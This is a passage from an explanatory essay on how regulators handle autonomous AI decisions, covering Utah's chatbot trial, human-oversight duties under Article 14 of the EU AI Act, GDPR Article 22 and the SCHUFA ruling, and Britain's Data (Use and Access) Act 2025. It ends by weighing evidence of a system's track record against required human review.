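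The power to withdraw permission is the most consistent safeguard. Utah can end its agreement at any time and for any reason, and California has suspended a large company. Withdrawing permission is easy while the system is small, but it would be much harder if half of Utah's patients relied on the chatbot and doctors' offices had cut their staff.

None of these regulators required prior evidence that the machine was an expert robot in Millar and Kerr's sense. The FDA required less, and Britain will require more if its standard works as written.

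### Rules that require a person whatever the record

By contrast, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them, however well the systems have performed. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

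These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, policing and helping to decide court cases or arbitrations, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Act's preamble states that a human must make the final decision in court. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle law.

Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks and degree of autonomy, but it does not require a person to approve every output. A clinic could let an eye test send its results directly to patients if trained staff could spot a malfunction, overrule a result and switch the system off. The Act is much stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

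In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Decisions based on health data face tighter conditions, so a clinic using an autonomous test would normally need the patient's explicit consent.

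A company can't avoid the rule by adding a person at the end. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A bank that refuses almost everybody with a low score has in effect let SCHUFA decide, just as a doctor who always follows the robot's advice has let the robot decide.

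Britain has loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. The Act keeps stricter limits on decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

The best argument for requiring a person to be involved is that it protects people before there is a reliable record of the system's performance, and from failures that the record doesn't include. Utah's trial shows the need for this, because it began with little evidence and the doctors' review has been its main safeguard since. Defendants and loan applicants also need someone with the power to correct mistakes, however rare.

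The argument for relying on a system's record is that requiring human review can do more harm than good. If a specialist had to confirm every result from the eye test, clinics without a specialist couldn't use it, and their patients would again go untested. Where a person does review the output, the research on overrides gives little reason to assume that decisions will improve.

Regulators could combine the two approaches by also requiring evidence about the overseers. The FDA asked what share of diseased eyes the machine would detect, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often a person will catch the machine's mistakes. A hospital could measure this by slipping cases with known errors into the overseers' ordinary work and counting how many they notice.
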